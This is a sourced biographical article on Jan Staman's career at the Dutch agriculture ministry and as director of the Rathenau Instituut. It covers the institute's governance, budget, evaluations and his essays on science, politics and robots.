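# Jan Staman: career before, during and after the Rathenau Instituut

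## From veterinary medicine to the Ministry of Agriculture, 1975 to 2002

Jan Staman, born in 1950, is a Dutch veterinarian and lawyer who directed the Rathenau Instituut from 2002 until he retired in early 2015. The institute is the Dutch public body for technology assessment and informs parliament and the public about new technology, including robots and artificial intelligence. Before joining it, Staman worked in a veterinary clinic and then spent about two decades at the Ministry of Agriculture. Afterwards he chaired the Council on Animal Affairs, which advises ministers on animal health and welfare, until February 2026.

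Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely social, ethical and political effects, done to inform parliament and public debate. It is broader than a safety test. When officials test a medicine made from the milk of a genetically modified cow, they check whether the medicine works and whether it harms the patient. Someone doing a technology assessment of the same medicine would also look at what the method means for the cow, who profits, which laws apply and whether citizens find it acceptable, preferably while parliament can still change course. The Dutch argued about such animals for most of the 1990s, and Staman took part as an official.

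The Dutch government set up an institute for technology assessment in 1986, according to Rathenau Instituut's *Who we are*. It was first called the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). In 1994 it was renamed after Gerhart Rathenau, a founding figure of Dutch science policy who had led the commission that recommended creating it. The education ministry funds the institute and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) houses it administratively, but neither decides its conclusions, and its director must be able to tell the government things it may not want to hear. Rathenau Instituut's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2008*, describes the institute as independent in content. The founding decree guarantees this autonomy, including over finances, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* by EPTA, the European network of such bodies.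 The minister appoints the board on the nomination of its sitting members.

### A veterinarian with a law degree

Most of the record of Staman's early years comes from a single interview he gave in 2018 to two fellow veterinarians, Sol and Knijff. They wrote it up as *Onderzoeken en overtuigen* ("investigating and persuading") for the seniors' platform of the Dutch veterinary association. The piece is friendly and relies almost entirely on Staman's own memory.

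Staman, a baker's son, grew up in Nijverdal, in the east of the Netherlands, and hesitated between human and veterinary medicine. To decide, he spent time at the hospital in nearby Almelo and with Gerard van Exel, the vet in Nijverdal. He chose veterinary medicine, mainly because of the respect Van Exel showed the people who brought him their animals.

After graduating in 1975, Staman stayed at the veterinary faculty in Utrecht, where he taught and worked across several disciplines in the clinic for companion animals. He told Sol and Knijff that a professor named Rijnberk, who was building up the field, taught him how much attitude and care matter and how important it is to make room for other people. He never considered a doctorate, and completed a law degree instead. He said law taught him that people reach solutions more easily by questioning one another, and that facts are essential but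 don't settle much alone, since one can usually find some facts to support any claim. This view fits his later work, though he was looking back over some thirty-five years when he described it.

Staman has degrees in law and veterinary medicine. *Een strategische agenda voor het ethiekbeleid van LNV* (Staman and Slob, 2009), a policy report from his time as director, prints "mr.drs." before his name. "Mr." is the Dutch title for a law graduate, and "drs." is the title for a graduate in another field without a doctorate.

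Sources differ on how long he stayed in Utrecht. According to the interview, he taught there for seven years. A short speaker biography from December 2013, on FCT-UNL's technology assessment page for a winter school in Lisbon, lists eight years on the research staff. Speakers or their offices usually supply such biographies, so both figures may well come from Staman, and the difference is probably just rounding. These figures are the only means of dating what came next. Counted from 1975, they put his departure from the faculty in 1982 or 1983.

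### Two decades at the ministry

That date agrees with the "two decades" at the Ministry of Agriculture that Sol and Knijff report, since Staman left the ministry in 2002. FCT-UNL mentions only "various appointments" in The Hague. The interview also mentions policy posts, a period at the VD (the state veterinary service), and projects, including one that joined the agricultural university in Wageningen with DLO, the ministry's research service. Neither account gives a job title, rank or year for any of these.

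According to Sol and Knijff, Staman often dealt with what they call the Achilles heels: the rules for practising as a vet, animal welfare, and biotechnology. These were the subjects on which a ministry close to farmers was most open to outside criticism. An independent source confirms his involvement in only one of them, biotechnology.

### The dispute over Herman the bull

In 1989 Gene Pharming, a biotechnology firm in Leiden, announced that it would breed genetically modified cattle. News of the first calf, who became known as Herman, followed in December 1990. *A calf is born* (Theune, 2001), a doctoral thesis at Wageningen, reconstructs the debate that followed. Herman carried an added gene that was meant to make his daughters produce human lactoferrin, a protein thought to prevent and control infections, in their milk. Nobody could tell whether this had worked until 1995, when the daughters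 had calved and gave milk. Theune gives this delay as one reason the debate lasted almost nine years. Another is that the Dutch are fond of cows and give them names, which they seldom do with pigs or laboratory mice.

Gene Pharming's partner in the experiment was an institute of DLO, so the ministry could not be impartial in this quarrel. It had to write the rules for a calf that its own researchers had helped to make. In the 1994–95 parliamentary session the minister reported on months of negotiation with the firm, which wanted to take over the care of the animals and move them elsewhere. The ministry, then the Ministry of Agriculture, Nature Management and Fisheries (LNV), wanted a new contract so that the conditions on which the government had accepted the research would still apply after the move. Theune writes that critics accused both partners in the experiment of not having fully informed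 parliament and the public.

This debate was mainly about what people may do to an animal, whereas earlier Dutch debates about modified micro-organisms had concerned risks to people and their surroundings. In the 1990–91 session, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, argued that researchers kill a modified laboratory mouse once the new trait has taken effect, but a modified cow has to go on living with the trait for the farmer to benefit. She wanted an ethical test before anyone approved such experiments, not only afterwards.

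The government largely came to agree. In the Ministerie van LNV's policy paper *Beleidsnota Landbouwbiotechnologie* (June 1993), ministers held that existing rules were sufficient for most biotechnology but made an exception for genetic modification, because it deliberately breaks through the natural limits of reproduction. They also made an exception for the cloning of animal embryos. The government had identified three categories of procedures on animals that needed regulation, in response to a report by a committee led by Egbert Schroten. Ethical review was to take place under the new Animal Health and Welfare Act, with a provisional committee carrying it out until that part of the act came into force.

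This took years. Late in 1994 the ministry sent draft licensing rules to many organisations, which are listed in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 1997). They included animal protection societies, the biotechnology industry, the KNAW and the Council on Animal Affairs, which Staman would chair much later. From 1 April 1997 the law forbade biotechnological procedures on animals without a licence, according to the *Jaarverslag 2007* of the Commissie Biotechnologie bij Dieren, the committee that advises the minister on licence applications.

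People in the debate summed up the choice behind the licence as "yes, if" or "no, unless". The first allows researchers to modify animals if certain conditions hold. The second, which a general ban with licences follows, forbids it until the researcher has shown a good enough reason. The reason for modifying the animal mattered a great deal in practice. Theune found that cattle resistant to mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, never won approval, and neither did lactoferrin for infant formula. Most participants did accept the production of human medicine as a valid reason.

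Theune's list of the people and organisations that took part in the dispute includes only two named individuals from the Ministry of Agriculture, apart from ministers and a state secretary. One of them is "mr. Drs. J. Staman", so he was a visible participant. The entry gives only his name and two titles, however, which is not enough to credit him with the licensing system.

The same list includes NOTA, which later became the Rathenau Instituut, and its manager, José van Eijndhoven. It also includes the lay panel of a consensus conference, in which ordinary citizens question experts and then give a verdict. This panel split fifteen to six. The ministry itself was using technology assessment by then. In the 1993 paper, the Ministerie van LNV listed this research as one of the government's tools for supporting public debate and announced a programme of it starting that year. Staman thus had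 some chance to see his future institute's work from the government's side about ten years before he went to lead it.

### Joining Wageningen and DLO

Sol and Knijff name one other large matter, the joining of the agricultural university and DLO. Both were in trouble by the mid-1990s. *The marriage of convenience that lasted*, a history in the Wageningen university magazine Resource, describes DLO as some fifty separate foundations, each with its own board, running at a loss and made lazy by dependable state funding. The university drew fewer than 500 new students a year. The education minister, Jo Ritzen, repeatedly suggested merging it into the veterinary faculty in Utrecht, where Staman had trained and taught. That faculty turned away as many applicants each year as began a degree in Wageningen. Officials at the agriculture ministry considered handing the DLO institutes to TNO, a large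 applied research organisation.

In the autumn of 1995 the agriculture minister, Jozias van Aartsen, asked the politician Bram Peper for advice. In his May 1996 report, Peper proposed a single knowledge centre in Wageningen, organised as a holding with one branch for university teaching and researcher training and another for applied research. The holding survived, but Resource says the split between teaching and research went too far because it would have required extensive changes in the law.

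The remaining steps were slow and mostly legal. Minister L. J. Brinkhorst set out many of them in a March 2000 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van LNV's *LNV-Beleidsprogramma 1999–2002* (2000). In December 1996 the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, agreed that the cabinet could work out its response to Peper. In July 1997 the minister informed both houses of the plan for DLO to leave the ministry and join the university, along with several smaller research bodies. Wageningen University & Research dates the minister's go-ahead to 1 September 1997. After a committee meeting on 30 September, the Tweede Kamer held a further debate, which also covered the closure of a DLO site at Haren. A deed of 9 December 1997 created the DLO foundation, according to Staatscourant's *Kaderwet LNV-subsidies* (1999). Van Aartsen signed the new centre's charter on 29 April 1998, the date Wageningen celebrates.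 DLO did not formally leave the ministry until 1 June 1999.

The university and the DLO foundation remained separate legal persons, although this is usually called a merger, because the university would otherwise have lost its status as a university. They were joined through their boards, with the same people on both executive boards and likewise on both supervisory boards.

Separating DLO from the ministry also created a legal problem. Some of DLO's institutes carried out inspections for the state. The Ministerie van LNV noted that an inspector could now also be a competitor, because DLO had to earn money on the market. In March 2000 the ministry and DLO were still discussing how to separate the two roles. DLO's researchers also envied academics who did not have to worry about customers, while the academics thought that working with companies would damage the university.

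Neither Brinkhorst's letter nor the magazine's history mentions Staman, so the interview is the only evidence of his part in the project. It leaves open whether he led part of the work, drafted texts or attended meetings. There is no particular reason to doubt that he was involved, since a vet with a law degree and at least ten years at the ministry would be a plausible choice for the job.

### The invitation of 2002

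In 2002 Staman was invited to lead the Rathenau Instituut. Sol and Knijff do not say who invited him, and FCT-UNL gives only the year of the appointment. Staman thinks colleagues saw him as someone who did not always have to be right, and who could make a point precisely, with the humour of his home region, Twente, and without making enemies. According to the interview, that reputation probably helped bring about the invitation.

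This is Staman's guess about what others thought of him, made sixteen years after the event, plus an inference by two sympathetic interviewers. It may be right, since an institute that has to be frank with the government that funds it could use a director with that gift. But his record offers an equally good and more ordinary explanation. He had spent years on a public fight over a new technology, in which the institute had also taken part, and he knew from the inside how a ministry works.

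## The Rathenau Instituut under Staman, 2002 to 2015

When Staman arrived in 2002, the Rathenau Instituut's only task was technology assessment. By the time he retired, it had a second task, a new founding decree and about fifty employees. The institute's annual reports cover much of this period in detail, but they are partly promotional, so the ministry's decrees and two outside evaluations are a better guide to how well it did.

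### A second task

The second task was science system assessment, the study of how the Netherlands organises, funds and uses its research. On nanotechnology, for example, a researcher would ask who pays for the laboratories, what they produce and whether another way of funding them would work better. The aim was to base science policy, and the political debate about it, more firmly on facts.

The Rathenau Instituut dated the new task to 2004 in a self-evaluation of June 2006. The education ministry dated it to 2005 in the explanatory note to the institute's new decree, the *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009). The 2004 date is probably more reliable, since the institute recorded it only two years later.

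In 2006 an outside evaluation by the Cornielje committee examined how the new task fitted in with the institute's work. The committee thought the task was badly needed and wanted it to grow faster, with more money. It also thought that only an independent body with some authority could do such work, and that the KNAW was the best home for it, provided written agreements protected the institute from the academy. The new task made that protection more important, because the institute now had to study a research system that included the KNAW and its own institutes.

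The staff working on science system assessment grew from four in 2006 to eighteen at the end of 2011, according to QANU's *Report regarding the Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2006-2011* (2013), the next outside evaluation. In 2011 the institute also took over the yearly overview of government spending on research (TOF). Its compiler, Jan van Steen, had collected these figures for more than twenty years, at first for the education ministry. He asked each ministry for its budgets and made estimates where he had to.

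The overview was only ten pages long, but members of parliament used it. The Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2012* quotes members of D66, a liberal party, who asked the government about the finding that the government's measures together would cut investment in science and innovation by ten per cent. A few months later Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party complained that the institute and the state secretary were flinging figures back and forth. Van Steen wanted to publish the data as raw as possible, to inform the debate without taking sides.

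### The director's position under the 2009 decree

The education minister, Ronald Plasterk, signed the new decree on 3 July 2009. It made assessing the science system a regular task of the institute and set out who controls what. The institute has no legal personality. The chair of the KNAW's general board represents it in law, and the director and staff are KNAW employees.

A separate board decides on the institute's programme. It has a chair and at most eight other members, whom the minister appoints for four years, renewable once. The board gained the right to nominate its own members in 2009. Until then, the KNAW and the WRR, a council that advises the government on long-term policy, had made the nominations. They kept only a right to be heard.

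The KNAW appoints the director, subject to the board's agreement. The director runs the institute from day to day, drafts the budget, prepares and carries out the decisions of both bodies, and attends board meetings as secretary. Rathenau Instituut's *Werkprogramma 2015* (2014) still lists Staman in that role, below the nine board members.

Staman could therefore propose the institute's subjects but not adopt them. Every two years the board adopted a work programme after consulting the KNAW, the WRR and the minister, who then sent it to both houses of parliament with comments. The board also decided the budget, but it needed the consent of the KNAW, which had to give reasons if it refused. If the KNAW and the institute disagreed about independence, either could refer the dispute to the minister, who could appoint a mediator to give binding advice.

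Staman had been director for seven years by then, under a decree from 1994. He and four department heads formed the management team. At the time of the 2012 evaluation, Frans Brom led technology assessment and Barend van der Meulen led science system assessment. The other two departments handled communication and operations.

### Staff and budget

The institute grew until 2013 and then shrank abruptly. The figures below come from its *Jaarbericht 2014*, the public version of its annual report. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents at the end of the year.

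| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 44.68 | 47.61 | 48.61 | 53.02 | 53.60 | 43.75 |
| Income (million euros) | – | – | 5.118 | 5.264 | 5.166 | 5.221 |
| Share from external clients | – | – | 9% | 7% | 9% | 15% |

Income stayed at about 5.2 million euros, as outside work replaced some of the institute's basic funding from the education ministry. Going by the percentages in the table, that funding fell from about 4.7 to 4.4 million euros between 2013 and 2014. Like other state bodies, the institute faced two rounds of cuts that would reach six per cent in 2015. In 2014 the government added an efficiency cut, rising to a permanent ten per cent. The institute responded by taking on more paid work for clients such as the European Parliament and the European Commission.

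Because paid work could threaten its independence, the Rathenau Instituut capped external funding at 25 per cent and checked each commission against its own aims. The share of external funding had doubled in two years, to 15 per cent.

Twelve people left the institute in 2014 and two joined, which reduced its staff from sixty to fifty. Eight of the twelve had worked in science system assessment. The institute stated that it had saved on materials and projects, not on staff. That is consistent with the departures if most of those who left had temporary contracts paid from project money. The share of permanent staff rose from 44 to 62 per cent that year. The institute's publication list for 2014 also includes three doctoral dissertations, so some of those who left may have finished their doctorates.

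### Work for parliament

The decree required the institute to contribute in particular to political judgement in both houses and in the European Parliament, and one way it did this was through expert meetings. In 2008 researchers working on security and privacy visited several politicians, including the senator Hans Franken, and together they came up with the idea of holding a session in the Senate. Fifteen experts briefed twenty members of parliament on linked databases, camera surveillance and police use of DNA. Franken was entirely satisfied and told the Rathenau Instituut that this was exactly what he thought the institute was for.

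The institute used the same format in May 2014, after Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance. In its briefing note, it explained that the intelligence law of 2002 was outdated. The law let the services collect only wireless traffic, such as satellite signals, in bulk, but most communication had since moved to cables. After a debate that September, the Senate adopted several motions. In one, it asked the government to refrain from unrestricted mass surveillance of innocent citizens. In another, it asked for a study by the institute on whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitalisation.

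In 2014 the institute counted 56 mentions of itself in parliamentary questions and papers, compared with 23 in 2012, although it may not have counted the same way in both years. These counts give some indication of the institute's visibility but very little of its influence, since a member can mention a study in order to dismiss it.

### Research facilities, safety institutes and male chicks

Three projects illustrate the range of the institute's work, which also included reports on robots and on what it called intimate technology. Staman led the institute, but others did the research.

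The first concerned public investment in large research facilities, such as telescopes, laboratories and digitised collections. Around 2008 Plasterk appointed a committee to advise which facilities deserved extra money, but nobody had a list of them. The science system assessment department, then under Peter van den Besselaar, made an inventory of the facilities and their funding, and compared how other countries handled such investments. There were more facilities, and more kinds of them, than people had assumed, and nearly every discipline relied on some.

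The committee used the inventory, published as *Groot in 2008*, to decide what counted as truly large. One of its members, the former space research director Johan Bleeker, called the exercise very useful but wished the institute would sometimes be more provocative and concrete. The committee's chair, Wim van Velzen, gave warmer praise, but it counts for less than Bleeker's because he also chaired the institute's board.

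*Verstand op veilig*, a June 2014 report by Blankesteijn, Faasse, Koens and Van der Meulen, dealt with public institutes that help keep the country safe, such as the weather service KNMI, the forensic institute NFI and the food safety institute RIKILT. Since the early 1990s the government had placed such bodies at arm's length and expected them to earn money on the market. Much the same policy had turned DLO's inspectors into possible competitors of the firms they inspected.

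The researchers found that this had caused confusion about the institutes' core tasks. Small specialisms that nobody would pay for in a normal year were at risk, although they could be crucial in a disaster. The Netherlands Vaccine Institute had already disappeared. The researchers wanted routine safety work, emergency preparation and commercial research to have separate funding, management and quality control.

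The Socialist Party questioned the government about the report. In September 2014 the justice minister, Ivo Opstelten, answered that the government did not share the worry about core tasks. He argued that private funding helps the institutes maintain the expertise and capacity that their legal duties require. This may well be true of skills that companies want to buy, but it doesn't really address the researchers' point about skills for which companies won't pay.

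The third project was a dialogue on a subject close to Staman's old profession. Dutch hatcheries gassed about 45 million male chicks a year with carbon dioxide because they would not lay eggs. The Ministry of Economic Affairs asked the institute to work out with those involved which alternatives would be both socially acceptable and commercially sound. Munnichs, Van Waes and Brom reported on the talks in *Op eieren lopen* ("walking on eggs").

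The participants discussed three options. Giving laying hens a luminous jellyfish gene met public resistance, as the modification of cattle had in the 1990s. Rearing the males would lose farmers money. Determining the chick's sex inside the egg looked most promising but needed more research. The state secretary received the report at the end of May 2014. The ministry, Leiden University, the poultry sector, the animal protection society and the company Ovo then signed a declaration of intent to develop the technique. This project had the clearest practical result of the three, perhaps because the ministry had asked for it and the parties who would have to act were already involved.

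### The evaluation of 2012 and 2013

The decree requires an outside evaluation every five years. In April 2012 the state secretary for education, Halbe Zijlstra, appointed a committee of six, led by the politician Annemarie Jorritsma, to evaluate the years 2006 to 2011 and report before October (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Instellingsbesluit Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut*, 2012).

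The committee's mandate expired before it finished its review. In November 2012 Sander Dekker, the chair of the institute's board, succeeded Zijlstra and became responsible for the review of an institute he had just helped to govern. The education minister, Jet Bussemaker, therefore renewed the committee's mandate in February 2013 (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Aanvullend instellingsbesluit Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut*, 2013) and responded to its report in Dekker's place.

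In March 2013 the committee gave a favourable verdict. It saw the institute as the most relevant link between technology and the formation of political and public opinion. The committee's best example was nanotechnology, where staff had gone to the lower house early with facts and pointed questions. But on the electronic patient record, members of the lower house had taken positions before anyone informed them properly, and facts no longer changed their minds. The Senate later brought in the institute and was very pleased with its help.

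The committee credited Staman personally with much of the institute's skill in getting research to policymakers. It called him a "political broker" with a strong affinity for research and reported that many interviewees considered him a great asset. This is the best outside evidence of what he was like as a director, though it rests on interviews and Staman was one of the interviewees.

The committee also had considerable criticism. Many members of parliament had never heard of the institute, although informing them was, in the committee's view, its main purpose. Outsiders found the institute's profile unclear, partly because it was so eager to take on new tasks, some outside its mission. The choice of subjects depended heavily on individual staff members. The committee also doubted that the communication department achieved enough for its size and experience, and could not tell what the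 institute wanted to be in ten years.

In 2006 the Cornielje committee advised the institute to approach individual members of parliament more personally. The institute replied that it did not work for particular parties or members, and QANU records that the Jorritsma committee accepted the tension between the two aims. The institute had also moved away from consulting citizens and towards the media, because in its experience citizen participation did not necessarily contribute to the debate. The committee supported an active media strategy but warned against expecting much from Twitter and Facebook.

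Bussemaker replied in June 2013 in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2013). She shared the positive view and expected the new chair, Gerdi Verbeet, who had presided over the lower house until 2012, to make the institute better known in parliament. The committee wanted separate communication strategies for the two departments, because technology assessment sometimes has to provoke while science system assessment has to supply neutral facts. Bussemaker disagreed. She thought the institute should put a reputation for reliable and independent information first, and then choose its approach subject by subject.

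The committee's judgement of scientific quality is the weakest part of the evaluation. The committee was very impressed, but the institute had chosen which five articles and five reports to submit for this assessment. The 2009 decree required a separate review by independent scientists beforehand, but the ministry and the institute had agreed to include that review in the general evaluation.

### What the 2017 evaluation adds

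A committee under the former environment minister Jacqueline Cramer evaluated the institute for the years 2012 to 2016. Staman led the institute for the first three of those years. Dekker was still state secretary, so the minister again appointed the committee. Its report, *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (2017), appeared in December 2017. The next education minister, Ingrid van Engelshoven, responded in April 2018 in a letter, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2018).

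The committee was again positive about the institute's standing and the quality of its work. It found that visibility in parliament had increased from 2015 but still had considerable room for improvement. Verbeet had been working on the problem since 2013, and the institute's own count of parliamentary mentions was already higher in 2014 than in 2012. The finding is therefore not necessarily a criticism of Staman, whose successor started in 2015.

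The committee also had trouble assessing scientific quality, because no suitable protocol existed for an institute that is not purely a research body. This problem dated from Staman's time. The Jorritsma committee had met it almost five years earlier and had asked for quality indicators, but it remained unsolved. Van Engelshoven asked the institute to try to draw up a protocol with its foreign sister organisations.

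The Cramer committee also proposed changing the institute's legal form by having it set up its own foundation and stay with the KNAW only for organisation and administration. The two earlier committees had preferred to leave it within the KNAW. Dialogic, the consultancy that drafted the report, explains that the KNAW cannot assess or direct the institute as it does its ordinary research institutes. Van Engelshoven promised to explore the matter with both parties but did not commit herself to a foundation.

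### Succession by Melanie Peters

In October 2014 the institute announced that Melanie Peters would succeed the retiring Staman on 1 February 2015. Peters had studied food technology and toxicology in Wageningen and earned a doctorate at Imperial College London. She researched kidney cancer at the University of Texas and then worked as a toxicologist at Shell in Amsterdam.

In 1998 Peters moved to the Ministry of Agriculture, where she dealt with veterinary medicines and hormones. Staman worked at the same ministry until 2002, so their time there overlapped, though they may not have worked together. She later ran campaigns at the Dutch consumers' association for six years and headed Studium Generale, Utrecht University's programme of public lectures and debates, for eight.

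Peters took over a programme that was already fixed. Staman had been in the working group that prepared the plans for 2015 and 2016, and when the board published them in December 2014, it announced that Peters would carry them out. Eefje Cuppen later succeeded Peters as director.

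## What Staman argued in public, on science, politics and robots

While others did the institute's research, Staman wrote forewords, a column and lists of the year's main themes, and co-wrote a longer essay. These are the best evidence of his own opinions as director, though he may not have chosen every word of the texts he signed. For example, the colophon of the institute's annual report for 2014 credits the text to Joost van Kasteren, including Staman's first-person list.

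### Getting stuck problems moving

Staman told Sol and Knijff in 2018 that getting stalled subjects moving again had shaped his career. He had noticed that people too often look for a solution in the same setting that produced the problem and keeps it going. His own method was to define the problem clearly, then check whether it also occurred in other kinds of work or other parts of life, and what people there had done about it. He also looked at what philosophers had said about it. He tried to devise a solution for his own case only after taking these steps.

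In the same interview he applied this method to insecticides. He thought their users could learn from how vets had dealt with antibiotics. He said he owed successes to the method, but the interview contains no example from his years at the ministry or the institute. Borrowing a solution works only if the two problems have similar causes, and he did not explain how he checked that.

The institute sometimes worked in a similar way. In October 2008, while it chaired EPTA, it held a conference in the lower house on what technology assessment could learn from others and asked outsiders and members of parliament for criticism.

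### Why facts do not settle political disputes

Staman's fullest statement on science and politics is *Beleid en het bewijsbeest* ("policy and the evidence beast"), an essay he wrote with Marjan Slob. The institute made it the subject of its twenty-fifth anniversary dinner in February 2012. The essay examines evidence-based policy, the idea that scientists supply neutral facts and politicians base their measures on them. It draws on interviews with the American science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and six prominent Dutch people from research, politics and government. One of the six, the economist Henriëtte Maassen van den Brink, sat on the institute's board.

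The main argument comes from Sarewitz, and obesity is the example. A sociologist points out that people with little education are more often overweight, a doctor mentions genes, and an urban planner blames streets that give people little reason to move. All three may be right, but each account suggests a different policy. A liberal politician can use the genetic finding and appeal to personal responsibility, while a social democrat can build playgrounds in crowded districts, and both can claim scientific support. Sarewitz calls this an excess of objectivity. More research adds more true accounts, so it often increases uncertainty.

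The member of parliament Jeroen Dijsselbloem recognised the problem. The government's economic planning bureau told him that performance pay for teachers would improve results, while the teaching unions sent him research that suggested the opposite. He wanted a short, factual overview of what was known, and didn't mind being told where there were gaps.

Slob and Staman concluded that policy can seldom be "evidence based" but can be "evidence informed". In their view, scientists who want to advise politicians should treat advising as a separate trade and decide whether they want to learn it. An advisory committee whose members disagree should say so, even under political pressure to agree. Politicians should never use a technical committee to silence critics when the real conflict is about values. Politicians who still want scientists involved should let them argue in public and make each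 one state what the real problem is.

This is convincing for problems with many causes, such as obesity, but less so for narrower questions. The official summary, Rathenau Instituut's *Wetenschap belangrijk maar nooit doorslaggevend voor beleid* (2012), gives fish stocks as an example where research can provide a shared basis for a debate about quotas. The essay is also weak on doubt that is created deliberately. It cites the claim that the tobacco industry held off restrictions for years by hiring scientists to question the harm of smoking. If several sound accounts are nearly always possible, politicians need a way to tell an honest minority view from a paid one. Slob and Staman leave this to the "scientific expert", a respected researcher with a feel for politics, but don't explain how the expert would do it.

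It is hard to tell which parts of the essay Staman wrote, but he alone signed the foreword, where he wrote that the Dutch did not talk enough about how people with knowledge and people with power should deal with each other. De Volkskrant, a national newspaper, interviewed him about the essay on 4 February 2012. The Rathenau Instituut quoted the line "Researchers must understand how politics works" from the interview.

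He had made a related point about energy a few years earlier, in his column in the Rathenau Instituut's 2008 annual report. Residents of Urk were resisting a wind farm, and people in Barendrecht were worried about a plan to store carbon dioxide underground. Governments and companies cited research, but this was not enough in conversations with citizens. Staman suggested that they start from their own uncertainties instead, which would at least make the government more credible, and involve citizens from the beginning.

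The institute's own research gave this some support. In focus groups on carbon dioxide storage, people said they didn't want it near their homes, but they mainly wanted to know whether it would help the country move to affordable, sustainable and reliable energy. Residents of Barendrecht also felt that others had decided behind their backs. But they feared for their health and the value of their houses too, and more openness would not necessarily have changed that.

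Staman also thought renewable sources could not meet Dutch energy demand in the coming decades, so it would be unwise to rule out carbon dioxide storage or, possibly, nuclear power. However, citizens whom the government involves from the beginning may want to rule out those same options. He found the Dutch too inclined to treat every problem as a chance to make money, and wanted substantial investment in sustainability alongside the profits.

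He wanted a wider debate on other technologies too. In a foreword for Rathenau Instituut on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve healthy people, he wrote that the subject was too important to leave to experts alone. In his 2009 foreword to the institute's *Leven als bouwpakket* ("life as a construction kit"), he wrote that the institute hoped the coming public dialogue on nanotechnology would leave room to reflect on technologies that could change the rules between countries and between groups of people.

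By 2012 he was less confident about dialogue. In his list for that year he noted that trust in science was still high but was very concerned about declining trust in politics. He wrote that the institute belonged to a tradition of deliberative democracy, in which people resolve conflicts through dialogue and debate. He thought the Netherlands had instead become an "agonistic" democracy, with groups constantly fighting one another, as on social media. He admitted this while leading an institute that organised debates, and he did not yet have an answer to the problem.

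He also doubted whether knowledge makes people morally better, citing the philosopher John Gray. In the Dutch text, published in Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarbericht 2012*, he wonders whether we must accept that a human being remains a nasty little animal. The English version is milder, describing mankind as "set in its ways".

### Who solves a complex problem?

In his last list, for 2014, Staman attacked the fashionable word "complex". He complained that it turned up at every conference, in every call for European research proposals and in every government paper, followed by the suggestion that only modern science could solve complex problems, preferably through "co-creation", in which researchers work with companies, officials and citizens. He called this a disastrous mistake, arguing that politicians have to make the decisions before anyone can solve anything.

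On the next page, the Rathenau Instituut recommended something that sounds much the same. Its researchers had spent four years studying joint knowledge production, in which the parties to a problem combine their interests, information and expertise. They looked at two Dutch climate research programmes that the government had funded from natural gas revenues. They found that somebody has to organise such cooperation, because researchers and interested parties see the problem differently, have different solutions in mind and work in different ways. Involving interested parties only for show had no effect. The report suggested using this experience for the European Union's "grand challenges", such as climate change, ageing and food security, for which the EU had reserved 31 billion euros until 2020.

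Staman had himself supported co-creation only two years earlier. In his 2012 list he wrote that research alone would not solve the grand challenges and that nothing would happen without both political direction and co-creation. He urged Europe to use co-creation effectively.

The two positions can mostly be reconciled. Joint work can produce better knowledge and show which options the parties would accept, but it can't give anyone the authority to choose between them. In 2014 Staman objected to the idea that science could take over that choice, which the researchers had not claimed. He had already written in 2012 that both the joint work and the choice were necessary.

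They still differ on the order of events, since in 2014 Staman put the political decision first. But the researchers found that the parties don't agree on what the problem is, so it may be better for them to work together before politicians decide. The institute's talks about male chicks went roughly this way, with the parties comparing the options before the ministry chose one. Staman's tone had also changed a lot since 2012, and he did not say why.

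### Universities and public institutes

In 2014 Staman argued that Dutch universities had to reinvent themselves. He thought they had all committed themselves to one model, the research university that sets its own standards of excellence. He drew on Jamil Salmi, a guest speaker at the institute that year, who had shown that there is no single ideal university. On this view, a country needs good institutions that differ from one another, because they can meet the demands of students, politicians and society only together. Staman supported this with a line he credited to Oscar Wilde, about being yourself because everyone else is already taken.

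Staman did not say who would decide which university does what, or how a university that gave up some research prestige would keep its funding. The institute's researchers and the universities' association, VSNU, wrote four scenarios rather than prescribing a model. The scenarios were based on two uncertainties: whether a university is mainly a public good or a private party, and how competitive its surroundings are. University administrators, students and others then used them to discuss questions such as who should pay.

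Staman argued in both lists that people undervalued public research institutes outside the universities. In 2012 he complained that discussions about evidence in policy usually turned to universities. He wanted a more prominent role for bodies such as the weather service KNMI, the public health institute RIVM and WODC, which does research for the justice ministry. In 2014 he went further and called such institutes the country's real knowledge base for making policy and protecting essential things. His examples were controlling infectious diseases, responding to disasters and setting production standards.

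*Verstand op veilig*, the institute's 2014 report on such bodies, supports part of this view, although Staman already held it in 2012. His years at a ministry with its own research service may also have influenced him.

Staman's "eye-opener" of 2014 was *Naar een lerende economie*, a report by the WRR. It noted that the basic research behind interesting breakthroughs had traditionally come from company laboratories such as Bell's and the Natlab of Philips, the Dutch electronics firm. Gerhart Rathenau had once directed the Natlab. Staman saw this as a reason to reject the supposed conflict between universities and the "top sectors", the industries the government had singled out for support. The examples show that companies can do basic research, but not that companies in the top sectors would pay for it.

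### *Overal robots*

In *Overal robots* ("robots everywhere"), Royakkers, Daemen and van Est (2012) studied robots in the home, care, traffic, the police and the army. Staman signed the book's foreword as director.

In it he predicted that robots would make life both more pleasant and more difficult. They would help people live at home for longer, make roads safer and eventually take over dirty, dull or dangerous work. But society would have to form an opinion on many new questions, such as whether it might become wrong to order soldiers to risk their lives if a robot could do the task, whether a country must make its traffic as safe as the best technology allows, and whether police officers would lose skills that took them years to acquire.

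Some of the questions Staman raised about robots had arguments on both sides. Supporters of remote-controlled weapons expected soldiers to suffer less psychologically and therefore make more rational decisions. Critics feared that distance would weaken an operator's moral sense. Robots might teach autistic people to recognise emotions in small, safe steps, but people who spend too much time with sociable machines might get worse at coping with rejection or making up after a quarrel. Staman called this social "de-skilling" and asked how to prevent it.

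He left nearly all of these questions open. He concluded that people should consider the opportunities and risks as early as possible, because it is up to humans to shape the automation of love and death. The questions about soldiers and traffic may not be entirely his, since they appear almost word for word in *Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* (2012), the Rathenau Instituut's policy brief on the book.

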